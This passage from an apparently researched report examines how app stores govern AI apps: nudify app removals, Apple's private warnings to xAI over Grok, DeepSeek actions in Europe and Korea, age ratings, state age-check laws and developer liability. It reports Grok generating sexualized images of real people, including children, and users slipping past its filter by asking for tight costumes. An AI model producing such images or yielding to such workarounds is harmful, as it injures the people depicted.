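| Tech Transparency Project and CNBC, January 2026 | 27 | 31 |
| Tech Transparency Project and Bloomberg, April 2026 | 15 | 7 |
| Indicator, during its reporting on Meta's ads | No reply | 3 |
| WIRED, November 2026 | 19 | Most were already gone |
| Total | 64 | 41 |

Apple's count for January was 28, one more than the researchers'. The table leaves out removals without a published number, such as the apps Google suspended after the October study and the several that Apple removed in July after legal action by San Francisco (Pal 2026, *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone*).

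The only known removals that came before a press enquiry are Google's, from the network that AI Forensics traced. If "most" of the 27 apps found on Google Play in September means at least 14, there were between 119 and 132 known removals. Of those, 105 (roughly 80% to 88%) followed outside notice, including all of Apple's.

These percentages almost certainly exaggerate the stores' dependence on outsiders. The public usually learns of a removal because a journalist asked about the app, while Apple does not announce the removal of apps it finds itself. Some of Apple's 360 removals for sexual content in 2025 may have been nudify apps that its own staff found. No one can calculate the true share unless Apple publishes how it learned of each violation.

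The pattern still fits the view that review shifts responsibility onto developers better than the view that it prevents harm. Google said of its approach in April, "When violations of our policies are reported to us, we investigate". The stores quickly removed dozens of apps once they had a list, so they could recognize violations when shown them. Making the list wasn't especially hard. For the April study, a small watchdog group tested 46 apps from Apple's store and 49 from Google's, and Apple's nearly 500 reviewers could repeat that work every week.

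## How did Apple handle Grok?

Grok was a harder case for Apple than most nudify apps, which come from little-known developers and which Apple could remove at little risk to itself. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot, and people can use it in its own app, on its website or inside X, Musk's social network. Because xAI both runs the model and publishes the app, Apple could pressure a model provider directly, which it normally can't do with a wrapper app.

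In early January 2026, Grok was altering photos of real people at X users' request to show them in bikinis, lingerie or sexual poses. EPIC, a US privacy group, cites an estimate of 3 million sexual deepfakes in 11 days, about 23,000 of them depicting children. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, a news summary, puts the number of images in the tens of thousands. The two figures may cover different periods or count different things, but Apple could hardly have missed abuse on even the smaller scale.

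### The senators' request

On 9 January, three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Edward Markey and Ben Ray Luján, told Apple and Google to suspend X and Grok from their app stores until X had dealt with the violations, according to Reuters' *Democratic senators demand Apple, Google take X and Grok off app stores* (2026).

The senators appealed partly to the companies' interests. Apple and Google defend their control over apps by saying that it keeps users safe. The senators wrote that inaction would "make a mockery of your moderation practices" and undermine that defence in court. *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, also contrasts the companies' inaction with how quickly they removed apps that let users lawfully report immigration enforcement, after pressure from the Department of Homeland Security. iDrop News' *Is Apple's 'Safe' App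 Store a Myth?* notes that one of these apps, ICEBlock, had been in Apple's store for at least three months before Apple acted. Apple may have moved quickly only after officials asked it to, but the senators had now made a request as well.

### Apple's private warnings

Apple didn't comment publicly at the time. Its side became known in April, when NBC News obtained the reply it had sent the senators on 30 January. Apple wrote that it had contacted the teams behind both apps after receiving complaints and seeing news coverage, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store*. It found both apps in violation of its guidelines and asked for a plan to improve moderation. It then judged the two apps separately:

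| Stage | X | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| First update | No decision reported | Apple rejected it because the "changes didn't go far enough" |
| Revised versions | Apple decided that X had "substantially resolved its violations" | Apple rejected it again and warned that it could remove the app |
| Later version | No further dispute reported | Apple approved it as "substantially improved" |

Apple rejected updates to Grok at least twice and approved one before the end of January. The version already in the store stayed there throughout. Rejecting an update couldn't stop Grok from making the images, because xAI's servers generate them. The rejections therefore mattered mainly as a warning that Apple might remove the app.

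Apple turned down two versions for not changing enough, so it evidently looked at more than whether xAI had written a plan. These rejections are some of the better evidence that review prevents harm. But Apple acted only after complaints and press reports, and in the quoted passages it doesn't explain how it tested Grok or how many failures it would accept from an app that had "substantially improved".

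### How much of the change was Apple's doing?

xAI announced three main restrictions in January, which The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* lists. It limited image editing to paying subscribers, restricted edits to pictures of real people, and blocked image generation in certain countries. Apple hasn't said which of these changes it asked for, or which came with which version of the app.

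MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* calls Apple "the instigator of the changes", but the timing doesn't establish that. Governments around the world were already protesting by 6 January, as Chan (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*. By 9 January, X had apparently stopped Grok from making images in reply to posts by non-paying users, according to MacRumors' *U.S. Senators Ask Apple and Google to Remove X and Grok Apps* (2026). Apple hasn't disclosed when it first contacted xAI, so that contact may have prompted this step or come too late to affect it. Charging for the tool did little about Apple's complaint, because subscribers could still use it to undress people in images.

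The blocks in particular countries look like a response to pressure from governments. Several governments had demanded internal data or threatened to suspend X and Grok, and CyberScoop reported that European and British regulators were moving towards investigations. Apple had no obvious reason to want Grok to refuse these requests in some countries and grant them in others.

The strictest measure was a worldwide block on altered images showing "real people in revealing clothing". Pressure from either Apple or governments could explain the block, since Apple wanted both apps to comply with its guidelines and some governments wanted xAI to remove the capability altogether.

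Apple's influence is clearest in Grok's own app. Much of the public anger was about pictures people had posted on X. Apple accepted the changes to X but kept demanding more from the Grok app, and xAI then changed that app again. Apple probably deserves some credit for these last changes, though nobody has published what they were.

### What could Grok still produce?

In early February, Reuters published a test in which nine of its reporters gave Grok a series of prompts after X had announced new curbs. Grok's public account on X was no longer producing large numbers of sexualized pictures. But the chatbot still made them on request, even after the reporters warned that the people shown were vulnerable or would be humiliated, according to LexisNexis' *Elon Musk’s Grok still produces sexualised images at times*.

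This raises doubts about Apple's approval of Grok a few days earlier. The published account mentions no elaborate tricks by the reporters, who stated outright that the subjects didn't consent. However, some of the prompts may have predated the approved version, and the reporters may not have used the iPhone app.

In April, on the same day as its story about Apple's letter, NBC reported that Grok was still making sexualized images of people without their consent. NBC had documented dozens of cases over the previous month. The volume had fallen significantly since January, but according to 9to5Mac, some users could still get around the restrictions to make images of women in towels, sports bras, "skintight Spider-Woman outfits or bunny costumes". X responded that it prohibits nonconsensual explicit deepfakes, monitors public use and analyses attempts to evade its restrictions as they happen.

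NBC's results are compatible with those of the Tech Transparency Project, whose researchers found the same month that the Grok app blocked their attempts to undress women in uploaded pictures. A filter can block a plain request for nudity but miss a request for a tight costume. A reviewer who tried a few obvious prompts would probably have approved the app, even though the users in NBC's report were getting around its filter.

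In June, another press investigation found sexual deepfakes of famous women on Grok's website. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that xAI and X didn't answer questions about the pictures but removed them soon afterwards. Finding them there shows a limit of Apple's bargain, because Apple doesn't review the website. The pictures might have been made before June, so they don't prove that Grok could still make them then.

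### Would a small developer have got the same treatment?

Some MacRumors readers thought not. One wrote that Apple would have pulled a small developer's app first and asked for a fix afterwards, and quoted former chief executive Tim Cook's assurance that the rules "apply evenly to everyone". The cases described earlier partly support this complaint:

| App | Apple's complaint | What Apple did |
|---|---|---|
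| Grok | Sexualized images of real people | Rejected at least two updates, threatened removal, then approved the app |
| PhotoMagic, a photo editor | Repeated violations in an attempt to evade review | Threatened to close the account and restricted submissions |
| Pocket Love, a roleplay chat app | "Overtly sexual" content | Rejected many versions, then closed the account |
| Cal AI, a calorie counter | Deceptive billing and bypassing Apple's payment system | Removed the app, then restored it after fixes |
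| Nudify apps reported in January | Tools for undressing people in photos | Removed 27 of them |

Small developers get repeated chances too. Pocket Love's developer submitted about 15 versions, far more than the Grok submissions known from Apple's letter. The threatened penalties differed more clearly. Apple reportedly threatened to remove one of xAI's apps, but it threatened to close the PhotoMagic developers' whole account.

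PhotoMagic is the closest comparison to Grok because it was also a general image tool with weak moderation. Apple sent PhotoMagic's developers a termination notice on 25 January, five days before writing to the senators about Grok. Apple also restricted PhotoMagic's submissions, while xAI could keep submitting new versions until one passed. PhotoMagic's developers tried to save their account by dropping Grok's model, at about the time Apple was approving Grok's own app.

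But Apple accused PhotoMagic of trying to evade review, and no report says that Apple accused xAI of this. Nudify apps are even less comparable to Grok. *Apple pulls AI ‘nudify’ app promoted in Meta ads* (Mendes, 2026) describes an app that let users make pornographic deepfakes of real people, including one of a woman resembling a prominent US politician. If an app's main purpose is to make such deepfakes, Apple has little reason to ask for a better version.

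Size doesn't always protect an app either. Apple removed two popular apps, *Fortnite* in 2020 and Cal AI in 2026. Both disputes involved bypassing Apple's payment system, which fits the explanation that review protects Apple's business. But Epic had deliberately switched on a forbidden payment option, while xAI could promise to restrict a feature that users were abusing. Apple may also have been cautious because xAI was already suing it for allegedly favouring ChatGPT and might have presented a removal as retaliation.

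### Was a private bargain reasonable?

Grok answers questions, writes code and does many other lawful things, and X carries news and conversation for people who never use its image tools. Removing either app would have penalized these users for a fault that xAI could correct on its servers. It also wouldn't have disabled copies already on phones or closed Grok's website. By keeping the apps in the store, Apple could reject successive versions and still threaten removal, and the number of abusive images did fall.

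Apple's patience hurt the people in the pictures. While Apple negotiated, anyone could still download an app that it had privately found in violation of its rules. A suspension like the one the senators proposed would have kept new users away and given xAI a strong reason to fix the app quickly. Cal AI's quick recovery suggests that a popular app can survive a suspension. Apple might reply that an image model is harder to fix than Cal AI's price displays, but that would have been a reason for a longer suspension.

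Apple's secrecy is harder to defend. Apple may need to hide how it detects violations, but newspapers around the world had already reported Grok's fault. If Apple had announced that Grok broke its rules, parents could have taken this into account, and other developers of image tools would have learned what Apple expected of them. Without an announcement, nobody outside the two companies could check Apple's judgement that Grok had improved enough, or hold xAI to the plan it had been asked to write. Confidential talks may have made xAI more cooperative, but Apple could have published the outcome once the talks ended.

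### What did Google do?

No known public record shows Google warning xAI, rejecting an update or removing either app over these images. Neither Google nor Apple published a reply to the senators, according to iDrop News' *The Grok-Apple Standoff*, and only Apple's reply reached the press. Google may have acted privately, as Apple did. Sherman wrote that both stores still listed Grok in early December 2026.

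Google had a clearer rule than Apple because its policy on AI-generated content already named nonconsensual sexual deepfakes as a violation. Apple's guidelines didn't name them until October 2026. If written rules determined how firmly a store acts, Google should have had at least as much action to report as Apple.

### From private demand to written rule

Apple's 8 June 2026 revision of guideline 1.2 contains a procedure much like the one it had used with xAI. Apple now asks for an improvement plan first and may remove the app if the response falls short. The February text had no such step, according to ConductAtlas' comparison, so Apple had asked xAI for a plan months before the guideline mentioned one.

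MacRumors mentioned Grok in its report on the June revision as an app that Apple had threatened under the same guideline, but didn't say that the dispute led to the new wording, and Apple hasn't either. Apple could also have adapted the idea from its Developer Code of Conduct, which already let developers seek reinstatement with a written improvement plan. IT之家's *苹果App Store新规落地，AI深度伪造迎来最严审核* (2026), a Chinese news report, relays 9to5Mac's view that the warning to xAI was part of the background to the October revision, along with the searches that had found nudify apps.

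The June wording could make treatment more equal, because a small developer can now cite a published rule that Apple asks for a plan before removing an app. But Apple may still remove an app immediately for "egregious or repeated behavior", and Apple decides what counts as egregious. Millions of sexual deepfakes in 11 days seem to qualify, so under the June wording Apple could have removed Grok at once or handled it as it did.

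## How do governments use app stores to control AI apps?

The senators who wrote to Apple about Grok could only ask it to act. Other governments order removals, require licences or make the stores check their customers' ages. They turn to the stores because a local regulator often has little power over a foreign developer. The Chinese chatbot company DeepSeek has no branch in the EU, although its app is available in German and targets users in Germany, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek faces possible removal from german app stores*. A German regulator might never collect a fine from DeepSeek. Apple and Google have European subsidiaries, and Apple divides its store into 175 storefronts, so it can withdraw an app from one country and leave it available elsewhere.

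Governments use the stores in three main ways:

| Method | What the government decides | What the store does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | That a particular app breaks the law | Withdraws the app from that country's store | DeepSeek in Germany, if the stores had agreed |
| Licence check | Who may offer a kind of service | Refuses apps that lack the licence | Generative AI in China |
| Age check | Which users need protection or a parent's consent | Establishes the user's age and asks the parent | Texas |

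All three mostly affect new downloads, and a chatbot's website may stay open. DeepSeek also publishes its models' files, so another company can offer the same model in its own app.

### DeepSeek in Italy, South Korea and Germany

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek on 28 January 2025 what personal data it collected and on what legal basis. By the next day the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's app stores in Italy. On 30 January the Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, because the company had replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. This order went to DeepSeek, not to Apple or Google, and came too late to explain the app's disappearance.

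South Korea's privacy regulator recommended that DeepSeek suspend its app until it complied with the country's data protection law. DeepSeek agreed, and new downloads stopped on 15 February 2025. The regulator later found that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without their consent. Downloads resumed on 28 April, after DeepSeek revised its privacy policy.

In Germany, the Berlin Data Protection Commissioner (2025) accused DeepSeek of breaking Article 46(1) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which requires safeguards for personal data sent outside the EU. On 6 May 2025 the commissioner asked DeepSeek to withdraw its apps from the German stores, stop sending data to China or meet the legal requirements for doing so. When DeepSeek did none of these, the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google on 27 June under Article 16 of the Digital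 Services Act, which lets anyone notify a platform of illegal content. Regulators normally punish GDPR violations with fines, and blocking an app would be new, according to heise online's *Berlin data protection authority wants DeepSeek to be blocked in app stores*.

| | Italy | South Korea | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal ground | GDPR | Korean data protection law | GDPR, Article 46(1) |
| Demand made of DeepSeek | Stop processing Italians' data | Suspend the app and fix the faults | Withdraw the app, stop the transfers or make them lawful |
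| Public demand made of the stores | None in the order | None; DeepSeek agreed to the suspension | Review a notice and decide what to do |
| Effect | App gone the day before the order | Downloads stopped for about ten weeks | The notice could not compel removal |

The German notice left Apple and Google to decide a difficult legal question. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's summary of his argument, the legal scholar Theodore Christakis doubts that DeepSeek legally "transferred" any data. Under the European data protection authorities' guidelines, a foreign company that collects data directly from people in the EU isn't transferring it, though it may be breaking other parts of the GDPR. If Christakis is right, the commissioner would have a better case against a German app that forwarded its users' questions to DeepSeek's servers, because a company in the EU would be exporting the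 data.

Christakis also argues that an Article 16 notice is the wrong tool, because it only alerts the platform to an allegation. A court would normally hear both sides before deciding whether DeepSeek had broken the law. Here the commissioner asked two American companies to decide, both of which offer AI products that compete with DeepSeek's.

The Korean approach was clearer for users because the regulator announced the suspension two days after downloads stopped and explained that it would last until DeepSeek complied with Korean law. The regulator used the suspension to press for changes, much as Apple used its threat to remove Grok, but did so publicly.

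### How do the stores check licences in China?

Since January 2023, China has required app stores to verify that "deep synthesis" apps have completed the necessary security assessment and registration. "Deep synthesis" is a legal term that covers text, images and voices generated by AI. Under further rules for generative AI services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, a company whose public service could influence opinion or mobilize people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities.

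About two weeks before those rules took effect, Apple removed more than 100 chatbot apps from its Chinese store. One developer published the notice it received, in which Apple said its app was associated with ChatGPT, which didn't have the permits it needed in China. The developer couldn't fix this by adding a filter or a consent screen, because the missing permit was for another company's model.

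China has since developed a separate procedure for wrapper apps. The national internet regulator registers the models, and its local offices register apps that call a model already on the national list. These apps must display the name and registration number of the model they use. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the national procedure and 105 apps or features had completed the local one. Since September 2025, stores have also had to ask developers whether their app generates content with AI and, if it does, check the developer's material on how that content is labeled. Huawei's AI declaration and its request for a security assessment report, described earlier, fit these rules.

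Chinese regulators can find out which model a registered wrapper app uses, while Apple's guidelines don't require developers to disclose this. But the Chinese rules also require generated content to uphold "core socialist values", so the registration that might expose an unsafe model also enforces censorship.

Apple uses a similar licence check for betting apps in Brazil. A developer who answers "yes" to the gambling question in Apple's age rating questionnaire must submit a new version of the app and enter the details of its Brazilian licence in the notes to reviewers. A reviewer can compare these details with a government record, which is much easier than judging a chatbot's answers. But the check relies on the developer's own answer, so a dishonest developer could avoid it until someone at Apple noticed the betting.

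### What rating does an AI companion get?

Age ratings also begin with a questionnaire, in which the developer declares what content the app contains and how often it appears. Apple's system turns the answers into a rating of 4+, 9+, 13+, 16+ or 18+, with different scales in some countries. Parental controls then use the rating to limit which apps a child can install. 9to5Mac reported that in 2025 Apple reminded developers to include the output of their AI assistants and chatbots when answering the questionnaire.

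Since 16 November 2026, Apple has asked developers whether their app includes "a virtual companion that engages a user in sexual or romantic content". Apple's *Age ratings values and definitions* describes such a companion as a persistent character, avatar or conversational partner, and includes both scripted and generated exchanges. Developers must answer when they submit an update or change their questionnaire, and all apps need an answer by 12 January 2027. A "yes" gives the app a minimum rating of 18+, and a rating of A18 in Brazil, 19+ in South Korea and 18+ in Vietnam.

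The change closes a gap. Apple's definition of "sexual content or nudity" includes mild romantic intimacy and "erotic or sensual dialog", but an app that contains these only infrequently can be rated 13+. A developer could have argued that most of a romantic chatbot's conversations were innocent. The new question applies regardless of frequency, so a single companion designed for romance makes the app 18+.

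It is less clear how the question applies to a general-purpose chatbot. Suppose a user tells the homework tutor to act as her boyfriend, and the model agrees. The tutor has no built-in romantic character, but the model may keep up the role for weeks if the app remembers earlier conversations. Apple doesn't specify whether a developer has to answer "yes" if users can create such a companion, or only if the app offers one. The tutoring company's safest option would be to make the model refuse such requests and test whether it does.

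The question is also limited to romance and sex. A chatbot could present itself as a lonely child's best friend, discourage the child from seeing other people and still avoid the 18+ rating. Apple's "messaging and chat" category doesn't cover such a chatbot, because it applies to users who communicate with each other. Apple's list of mature themes includes horror, drugs and swearing, but not emotional dependence. If Apple wanted the rating to reflect the main risks of companion apps, it would have to ask about friendship as well.

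Public evidence of wrong ratings mostly concerns apps other than companions. In a letter to Apple dated 30 July, Senator Ossoff's office (2026) cited research suggesting that some apps were wrongly rated as suitable for young children. The Tech Transparency Project's October study showed that a test account for a 13-year-old could reach nudify apps even with parental controls on. Researchers could test companion apps the same way, by recording each app's rating, trying to install it from a child's account, and checking whether the companion flirts. Repeating the test after 12 January would show whether developers had answered honestly and whether Apple had corrected those who hadn't.

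An 18+ rating stops a teenager from installing an app only if a parent has turned on parental controls or a law requires the store to check ages.

### Which age laws are in force?

Several American states have passed laws regulating app stores, most of them called App Store Accountability Acts. The Texas law, SB 2420, is the first to take effect. It requires a store to establish each user's age category by a "commercially reasonable" method and to get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app or buys something in it.

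Suppose a 12-year-old in Dallas opens a new Apple account and wants to download the homework tutor. Apple determines that the child is under 13, shows a parent the app's age rating and how it uses data, and asks for consent, which the parent can later withdraw. The tutoring company can then request the child's age category from Apple. *Key Developments With State App Store Accountability Acts* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, warns that knowing a child is under 13 may give the company further duties under federal children's privacy law.

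Texas also requires developers to report significant changes, including those that materially alter an app's functions or the user's experience, so that the store can ask the parent for consent again. This requirement could cover changes that app review misses, such as new server instructions that give a homework tutor a romantic character. Apple leaves it to developers to decide which changes are significant. When a model provider replaces its model, a developer may not be able to tell whether the change is significant, because the new model's behaviour may become apparent only through use.

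The table gives the position of the main laws and the federal bill, as far as court rulings and legislation had taken them by late 2026:

| Law | Status | How the store learns the user's age | Parental consent for downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | In force since late May 2026 while an appeal continues | Verification by the store | Required for minors |
| Utah | Takes effect on 6 May 2027 | Verification by the store | Required for minors |
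| California | Starts on 1 January 2027 | The account holder states it when setting up the device | Not required |
| Federal App Store Accountability Act | A bill | Would follow an approach like that of Texas and Utah | Would be required for minors |
| Brazil | In force since March 2026 | The store must use proportionate, auditable checks | Required for minors |

Louisiana has delayed its law until 1 July 2027, while Alabama's starts on 1 January. The laws also differ in which accounts they cover. Apple applies the Texas rules only to new accounts, so a pupil who already had one before June 2026 may never encounter them. The law firm Loeb & Loeb (2026) notes that the Utah and Alabama laws cover existing accounts too.

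Utah's legislature took enforcement of its App Store Accountability Act away from the attorney general and left it to private lawsuits. This ended the constitutional challenge to the law, because the challengers no longer had a state official to sue. Louisiana leaves enforcement to its attorney general and allows no private suits, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparing Enacted App Store Accountability Acts*.

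California requires much less of the stores. A parent who sets up a child's device enters the child's age, and the device then sends developers only an age bracket, such as "under 13", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Age verification signals* (2026). Nobody checks the age the parent enters. Devices set up before 2027 come under the law on 1 July 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert. The law leaves more of the work to developers, and the large technology companies that opposed the Texas and Utah laws reportedly supported it.

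Representative John James offered a version of the *App Store Accountability Act* (2026) in a U.S. House committee in March. The Federal Trade Commission and the states would enforce it. House negotiators later left it out of the KIDS Act, a larger package on children's safety that the House passed on 29 June by 267 votes to 117, according to White's *US House passes the KIDS Act*. The idea may return through the Senate. Tech Policy Press' *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children's Online Safety Legislation Passes the House* cites a report that the White House was working with Senator Marsha Blackburn on a package that would include it.

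Brazil's law on children's online safety requires age checks at the store. It also bars services from relying on users' own statements of their age when they offer content unsuitable for children. Developers who disagree with Apple's rating in Brazil can ask the Ministry of Justice for an official one, which Apple then displays. American developers have no comparable public body to ask.

### What have the courts decided about Texas?

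Judge Robert Pitman blocked the Texas law on 23 December 2025, days before it was due to take effect, finding it likely unconstitutional. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Apple and Google, had sued. So had two students and the organization Students Engaged in Advancing Texas, who argued that the law burdened minors' freedom of speech, the National Law Review reported.

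The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, lifted the block on 28 May 2026 without giving reasons. Goldman, a law professor, objected in a blog post, *Fifth Circuit Keeps Doing Fifth Circuit Things*, that a court which changes the legal position without explanation makes its decision almost impossible to appeal. The court gave its reasons on 4 June in *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2026), an order that let Texas enforce the law for the rest of the appeal.

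The Fifth Circuit judges disagreed with Pitman mainly about how strictly to examine the law. Pitman had applied strict scrutiny, under which a state must show that it used the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling aim. The Fifth Circuit thought the law regulated commercial speech at most, so Texas needed only a "reasonable fit" between its methods and its aim. The judges reasoned that an app listing proposes a transaction, and that users of "free" apps give their data in exchange.

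The Supreme Court declined to intervene on 6 July, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court won't block state from enforcing age verification law* (2026). None of these decisions settles whether the law is constitutional. The Fifth Circuit heard the appeal itself on 4 August and appeared to be considering sending the case back to Pitman, according to Swift's *US appeals court mulls constitutionality of Texas app store law* (2026). Pitman would then have to weigh the law's constitutional uses against its unconstitutional ones.

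The judges also discussed whether an app store is more like a bookshop or a shopping mall. The First Amendment protects a bookseller's choice of books much more strongly than a landlord's dealings with tenants. Apple reviews every app and rejects those it finds "over the line", which makes its store seem more like a bookshop. But the law doesn't tell Apple which apps to stock, and a bookshop may also have to check a customer's age before selling some goods.

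### Would age checks protect children from chatbots?

Supporters of these laws point out that minors generally can't make binding contracts, yet downloading an app means accepting its terms. Utah senator Todd Weiler argues that most other businesses already respect this principle and that app stores should too (Deseret News, 2026). James compares app stores to corner shops, which can't sell some goods to children. In Biometric Update's *Age verification fight erupts as Congress moves to regulate online spaces*, James also argues that app stores are the logical place to check ages because nearly all apps pass through them. One check there could replace separate checks by hundreds of developers.

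Apple objects that everyone would have to hand over sensitive information "just to download an app", even a weather or sports scores app. Google also lobbied against Utah's law on privacy grounds, while X and others welcomed it because it made the stores responsible for verifying users, according to an earlier Deseret News article (2026). Both sides have commercial motives. Requiring a parent's consent for each purchase could reduce the stores' sales, while social media companies would avoid the cost and unpopularity of checking ages themselves. ACT (2026), an app developers' association partly funded by Apple, calls the federal bill "Meta's".

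The privacy objection is strongest for apps that pose little risk. Texas makes adults prove their age before downloading a calculator app, and lets the app's developer learn that a user is a child. The objection is weaker for a sexual companion app, whose developer would otherwise have to check ages itself or admit children. A narrower law could require proof of age only for apps rated 18+, but it would depend even more on accurate ratings.

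Free-speech groups object to the same breadth. ITIF's *Amicus Brief to the Supreme Court of the United States* (2026), filed by a technology policy think tank, accuses Texas of trying to "age-gate internet use". Apps include newspapers, Bibles and encyclopedias, and a 17-year-old would need a parent's permission for all of them. The Fifth Circuit responded that a shop selling protected works still has to follow ordinary commercial rules. But a teenager can buy a newspaper in a shop without a parent's permission, so the comparison doesn't fully answer the objection.

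For AI apps, the greater weakness is that parents have to rely on the listing, which may be inaccurate. The Fifth Circuit quoted a brief in which two child safety groups claimed that chatbots had encouraged children towards self-harm, often inside apps that stores presented as safe for young teenagers, but the court did not itself find this. If the claim is right, a consent screen that repeats the store's age rating won't help parents much. Texas lets stores rely in good faith on developers' ratings, and protects developers who apply "widely adopted industry standards" consistently and in good faith. Utah and Louisiana require developers to assess whether an app is suitable for minors, which gives developers more reason to test their chatbots.

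### Is a store that enforces the law still a private governor?

ITIF says Texas has "deputized" the stores as "government-mandated gatekeepers". This resembles Van Loo's account of firms that police others on behalf of regulators more than the private governance described at the beginning, in which Apple writes its own rules. How much a store still governs depends on how much the government leaves it to decide. Apple has little to decide when it checks a Chinese registration number, but when Berlin's commissioner sends a notice, Apple has to judge whether an app is illegal, a task usually reserved for public authorities.

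An app store can follow one country's law and still set its own policy for the rest of the world. Brazil may have prompted Apple's new age rating questions about romantic companions and location sharing. It requires a rating of A18 for romantic companions and A16 for apps that share a user's location. Apple made companions 18+ worldwide, but it still lets apps that share location be rated 4+ in most countries.

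A store can also use its private powers to do what a government wants without a legal order. Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting immigration enforcement, after pressure from US officials. The senators wanted Grok removed in the same way. No court had first examined whether either app was illegal.

When a government publishes an order, the developer can challenge it in court, and everyone else can read the reasons. Without a published order, the developer can contest only Apple's decision, and Apple's agreement lets it drop an app without cause. A developer can instead sue the officials, as ICEBlock's did in December 2025, because the US Constitution forbids them to coerce a private company into suppressing speech. But a developer who sues must prove that the officials coerced Apple rather than persuaded it, and the best evidence may be in private calls and messages.

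In its transparency report for 2022, Apple said it had removed 1,474 apps at governments' request, 1,435 of them in China, but did not name the apps. A chatbot's users couldn't tell from this total whether their app was removed because it leaked data, lacked a licence or displeased an official. Apple and Google could publish each request with the name of the app, the authority that made the request and the law it cited, unless a court forbade it. South Korea's regulator published most of this information about DeepSeek, and the app returned ten weeks later, which suggests that openness didn't prevent a settlement.

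## Who is legally responsible when a listed AI app causes harm?

Suppose a boy uses a face-swap app from Apple's store to make a fake nude of a classmate and posts it in a group chat. The classmate could try to sue the boy, the app's developer, the company whose model made the picture, or Apple. The boy and the developer are most obviously at fault. But the boy probably has no money and the developer may be an anonymous company abroad, so her lawyer will seriously consider suing Apple, which listed the app and may have earned a commission on it.

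Critics who accuse the stores of "shifting liability" onto developers can mean three different things:

| Meaning | Who decides | What moves to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The store, when it writes its developer agreement | The duty to reimburse the store for claims and legal fees |
| Law | Legislatures and courts | Claims that victims can't bring against the store |
| Cost of compliance | The store and regulators, through their rules | The cost of filters, consent screens, age checks and testing |

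Legal responsibility and financial cost don't always go together. Apple can't change a victim's legal rights by rewriting its developer agreement, but it can require developers of certain apps to carry insurance that covers Apple. The developer of a homework tutor app pays for a filter even if nobody ever sues.

### What do developers promise the stores?

Under Apple's developer agreement as of August 2026, developers are "solely responsible for developing Applications that are safe", even if Apple has "reviewed, tested, approved or selected" the app.

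Developers also agree to indemnify Apple, which means covering its losses if someone sues. The indemnity extends to claims by users, parents, school districts and governments over "age-inappropriate, bullying, addictive, violent, or otherwise harmful content". If the tutor's model encouraged a pupil to harm herself and her parents sued Apple, the tutoring company would have to pay Apple's legal fees and any damages. The company could try to recover the money from the model provider, but only as far as the provider's terms allowed.

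In another clause, Apple warns that its software and services aren't intended for developing apps in which errors could lead to death or personal injury, and makes developers cover any losses from such use. Read literally, this would include a chatbot that advises on medicines, even though Apple's guidelines allow medical apps under certain conditions.

Google's agreement, effective 5 February 2024, similarly makes developers solely responsible for their products and for obeying the law worldwide (Google, 2024). In the agreement, Google also states that it "does not undertake an obligation to monitor the Products or their content". Google does check apps, but developers can't require it to.

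Google added an exception to its developer indemnity in February 2024, according to its *Summary of Changes*. Developers don't have to cover losses to the extent that Google's own negligence, wilful misconduct or breach caused them. If Google ignored repeated warnings about a nudify app, the developer could argue that Google should bear part of the loss. Apple's indemnity applies only as far as the law permits, but the clause itself has no exception for Apple's negligence.

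### Why doesn't the contract bind the classmate?

A contract binds only the people who agree to it. Apple and the developer can agree on which of them ultimately pays when an app causes harm, but they can't waive the right of someone outside the contract, such as a user's classmate whom the app harmed, to sue either of them.

The classmate can't normally enforce the developer's promises to Google either, because Google's agreement gives that right only to Google's own group of companies. If the developer promised that its app would respect people's rights and then broke the promise, Google could act on the breach, but she would need a legal claim of her own.

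Users have accepted the store's terms. NetChoice, a trade group that supported Apple in court, notes that those terms exclude liability for damages "arising out of or related to use of" other companies' apps. A court may enforce that exclusion against a user, but it does not obviously apply to someone who only appears in the user's photo.

An indemnity is also worth only what the developer can pay. If a court ordered Apple to pay the classmate $1 million and the developer had $50,000, Apple would have to cover the other $950,000. Apple therefore gets the most protection from honest companies with assets and almost none from the operator of a network of disposable nudify apps.

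A proposed settlement with Amazon shows how valuable an indemnity can be when developers have money. The plaintiffs had spent money in "social casino" apps, which sell virtual chips for games such as slot machines. Amazon would pay $2.5 million up front, and the plaintiffs' lawyers would use Amazon's indemnity rights to pursue 32 developers (Helling, *Proposed Settlement of Amazon Social Casino Lawsuit*). Customers could recover more than $200 million this way, according to Dawson (2026) in *Amazon settlement lets consumers chase $200 million from social casino app makers*.

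The developers asked to join the case to object to the deal. They argued that they would owe $140 million, according to Law360's *Amazon's Deal To End Gambling Suit Draws App Makers' Ire*. On their figures, Amazon would pay less than 2% of the total, although it had earned a 30% commission on transactions in its store. The deal, filed in July 2026, needs a judge's approval. If approved, it will shift liability from Amazon to the developers, but it will also give Amazon's customers a way to recover money from them.

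### What does Section 230 protect?

In the United States, the stores' main legal protection is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. It prevents courts from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. It doesn't protect the person who created the information, and it doesn't block federal criminal charges or intellectual property claims.

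Congress passed the law partly because of a 1995 case against Prodigy, an early online service. A New York court had held that Prodigy could be liable for a user's post because it moderated its message boards. The ruling gave services a reason not to moderate at all. EPIC's *In re: Casino-Style Games Litigation* calls this the "moderator's dilemma", in which a company has to remove everything harmful, remove nothing, or stop hosting other people's content.

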